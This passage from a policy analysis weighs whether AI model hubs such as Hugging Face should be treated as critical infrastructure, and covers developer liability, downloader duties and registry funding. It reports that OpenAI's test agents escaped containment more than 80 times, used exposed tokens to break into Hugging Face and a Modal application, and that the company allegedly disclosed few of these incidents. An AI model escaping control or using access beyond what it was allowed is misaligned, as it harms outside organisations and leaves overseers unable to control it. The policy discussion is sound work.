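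Several facts support Krell. Witnesses told Congress that CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted that departments would fight over who should lead on AI. Designation can also lose its value. After election systems were designated critical infrastructure in 2017, election offices gained a federally funded centre for sharing threat information, but the government stopped paying for it in 2025.

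Supporters of designation can reply that the help is worth having. Designated companies get access, often for free, to incident response, security software and current threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop. That could be valuable to a volunteer hub. Hugging Face can buy most of those services, but not classified intelligence about a foreign government's plans.

Americans for Responsible Innovation evidently does not think the label is enough either, since it also wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force that would audit data centres and develop enforceable standards with AI companies. If those standards would provide most of the benefit, a government could write them for hubs without designating them. Of the main objections, this is the strongest against the American case for designation, though it does not weaken the case for duties.

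### Should the developers of agents be responsible instead?

Some people may find it perverse to regulate the victim of the July intrusion. Hugging Face did not start the agents, and OpenAI could have prevented the attack by containing them properly. Making whoever creates a danger pay for it also gives them a reason to reduce it. If governments punish companies that report breaches, other victims may disclose less.

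California has taken this approach. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, applying the second premise of the case for designating hubs to a different company.

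California is suing OpenAI under two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct qualifies because it could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

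The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fine would be $200,000 per defendant. If it counted a million misled customers, the fine would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A court order about how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more to hubs than the fines.

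OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is that widespread, a rule for all developers would be better than a suit against one, and would take effect before the next intrusion. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

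Xinhua reports that the complaint also says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. It is unclear how many of the rest reached another company's systems. A hub would need that number to estimate its risk from stray agents, and only the developers can supply it.

State reporting laws would not reliably get a warning to the hub. California's law for large AI developers treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer can also qualify. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. Under both laws, developers report to the state, which may not help the company whose servers the agents have entered. A more useful rule for hubs would require a developer to tell the owner of any outside system as soon as it learns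 that its agents got in. If OpenAI had traced its agents' use of exposed Hugging Face tokens in May and reported it, the hub would have had about six weeks to search for other exposed tokens.

Duties on developers and duties on hubs can't replace each other. Many attackers have no developer whom a court could reach. The thieves who took LiteLLM's publishing token were not OpenAI's agents, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore a Californian court order. People can also run open-weight models on their own machines, where no developer supervises them. Duties on hubs, however, don't cover attacks on other companies. OpenAI's agents took over an application at Modal before they reached Hugging Face, and the next group of agents may attack a company that no one thinks of as infrastructure.

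### Should downloaders protect themselves?

A company that loads a stranger's file without checking it takes an avoidable risk. It can pin a model to an approved version with one extra line of code, and it can keep its own store of approved copies. It also knows what it will use the model for, which the hub doesn't. If a dictation firm uses a speech model, for example, only the firm can sensibly test whether the model transcribes drug names correctly. On this view, people who receive a free file from a free service should not expect the service to guarantee it.

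Many companies don't take these steps, as the unpinned LiteLLM installs in March showed. Garrett describes "shadow downloads", in which employees fetch models directly from public sites, so the files bypass the company's scanning and don't appear in its records. A company can't check a model against a list of compromised files if it doesn't know it has the model.

Relying on downloaders alone to check files would be expensive, though. If each of the 200,000 companies on Hugging Face spent one working day a year, at $500 a day, checking where its models came from, the total cost would be $100 million a year, mostly for repeating the same checks on the same popular files. Small firms would skip the checks, and the hospitals that use their products would not know.

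Lawyers and economists often recommend placing a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That is the hub for an altered file in its storage, the developer for an agent that escapes from a test, and the company selling the product for a model that performs badly in it. Because these are different failures, a duty on one party mostly supplements the duties on the others.

Duties on a hub can also make it much easier for users to meet their own responsibilities. If Hugging Face's download software recorded the exact version on first use and refused unexplained changes afterwards, developers would get the benefit of pinning without having to remember to do it. Large companies would still need to decide which versions to approve. A duty on commercial downloaders would have a precedent in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will place a similar duty on manufacturers.

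### Who should pay?

On 23 September 2025, eight organisations, including the operators of PyPI, Maven Central and Rust's package registry, published a joint statement, which the Eclipse Foundation reproduces. They said that a few organisations pay for most of the infrastructure while most large commercial users contribute nothing. Automated build systems make this worse by repeatedly downloading the same packages instead of keeping copies. Some companies also use the registries as free worldwide delivery for software that works only with their paid products.

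The signatories called the situation "not (yet) a crisis" and proposed that commercial users help fund registries in proportion to their use. Registries could also charge heavy users for faster or more reliable access, or sell extras such as usage statistics, while keeping ordinary access free.

By May 2026 a larger group had formed a working group on funding. OpenSSF expects the world's package registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Even if the total were $100 million, that would be only $10 per million downloads. Companies could easily afford to share this cost, but each can keep downloading without paying. The group prefers paid services that leave access free for individuals, rather than a separate charge for each download. It also acknowledges that no registry currently does every part of the job in depth, including security.

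The signatories are asking for money, so they have an interest in the outcome, and Sonatype sells security products as well as running Maven Central. Their account of the funding is still credible. Alpha-Omega, for example, says it has funded security staff, development work and audits at registries since 2022.

Hugging Face, by contrast, has paying customers, and Nvidia would presumably not pay $12.93 billion for it without expecting to benefit from owning the hub. At the prices assumed earlier, outside copies of 10,000 models and a $200,000 test would cost about $320,000 a year, or 0.0025% of the purchase price. Staff and isolated servers would add to that, but nobody has published an estimate of their cost. Public money for these measures would mostly benefit Nvidia's shareholders.

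The owner's wealth should affect who pays for security more than what standard a hub must meet. A bad file does the same harm whether it comes from Hugging Face or from a site run by three volunteers. If a volunteer site becomes popular enough to need an independent test, the companies using it or the government should pay for one. A wealthy owner can pay for its own test, although it might recover the cost by charging for storage that is now free. A regulator could limit this risk by keeping the required measures cheap per user, but it could not force a company to run a free service forever.

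A single owner that pays all the costs of a service also controls it and can change its priorities. An outside log or archive of the hub's files is meant to check the hub, so some independent funding would make it more trustworthy.

### Three courses

| Course | What a government would do | What it assumes | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full designation | Add the largest hubs to the critical infrastructure list, with help and any duties that follow | A hub's failure would be serious enough to qualify, and an agency has the staff to act | In the United States, few duties follow and CISA has shrunk |
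| Specific duties without designation | Require certain measures of hubs above a set size or with certain functions | Lawmakers can define a hub, choose useful measures and pay someone to check them | Rules may age badly, and no American regulator has this job |
| Public funding with voluntary standards | Pay for audits, staff and shared tools, and publish standards | Hubs want to improve but lack money | npm and Hugging Face had money and still left known weaknesses open |

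Full designation makes the most sense if the main danger is a hostile government, because officials may have intelligence that a hub can't get elsewhere. It could also help in an emergency by settling in advance whom the hub should call. But it is an indirect way to make a hub isolate its servers, because an American hub could be designated, attend the meetings and still leave credentials on the machines that open strangers' datasets.

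Specific duties follow more directly from the four premises, which describe a company that can prevent harm to others at low cost but may not do so without pressure. A lawmaker would also need to show only that the measures were worth their cost, not that a hub's failure would debilitate the whole country. Imposing these duties would be politically as well as technically difficult. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing for new models, according to OpenMined, so a new federal regulator for hubs seems unlikely soon. Federal agencies could write the same measures into their contracts with hubs, but a hub would accept them only if it wanted the government's business enough.

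Public funding with voluntary standards has worked at PyPI, where outside money paid for short-lived tokens and security staff. This approach suits organisations that would do the work if they could afford it. It is much less convincing for npm, which Microsoft owns and which took years to turn off install scripts, or for Hugging Face under Nvidia.

A government could combine these approaches by imposing duties on large commercial hubs and funding the same measures at volunteer ones. The EU is closest to this because it already has duties that depend on a company's size, and it could fund small hubs without changing those duties. The United States would have to start with either a new law or its own contracts. Officials could designate a hub later if they found that it needed intelligence or emergency help that the other measures didn't provide.
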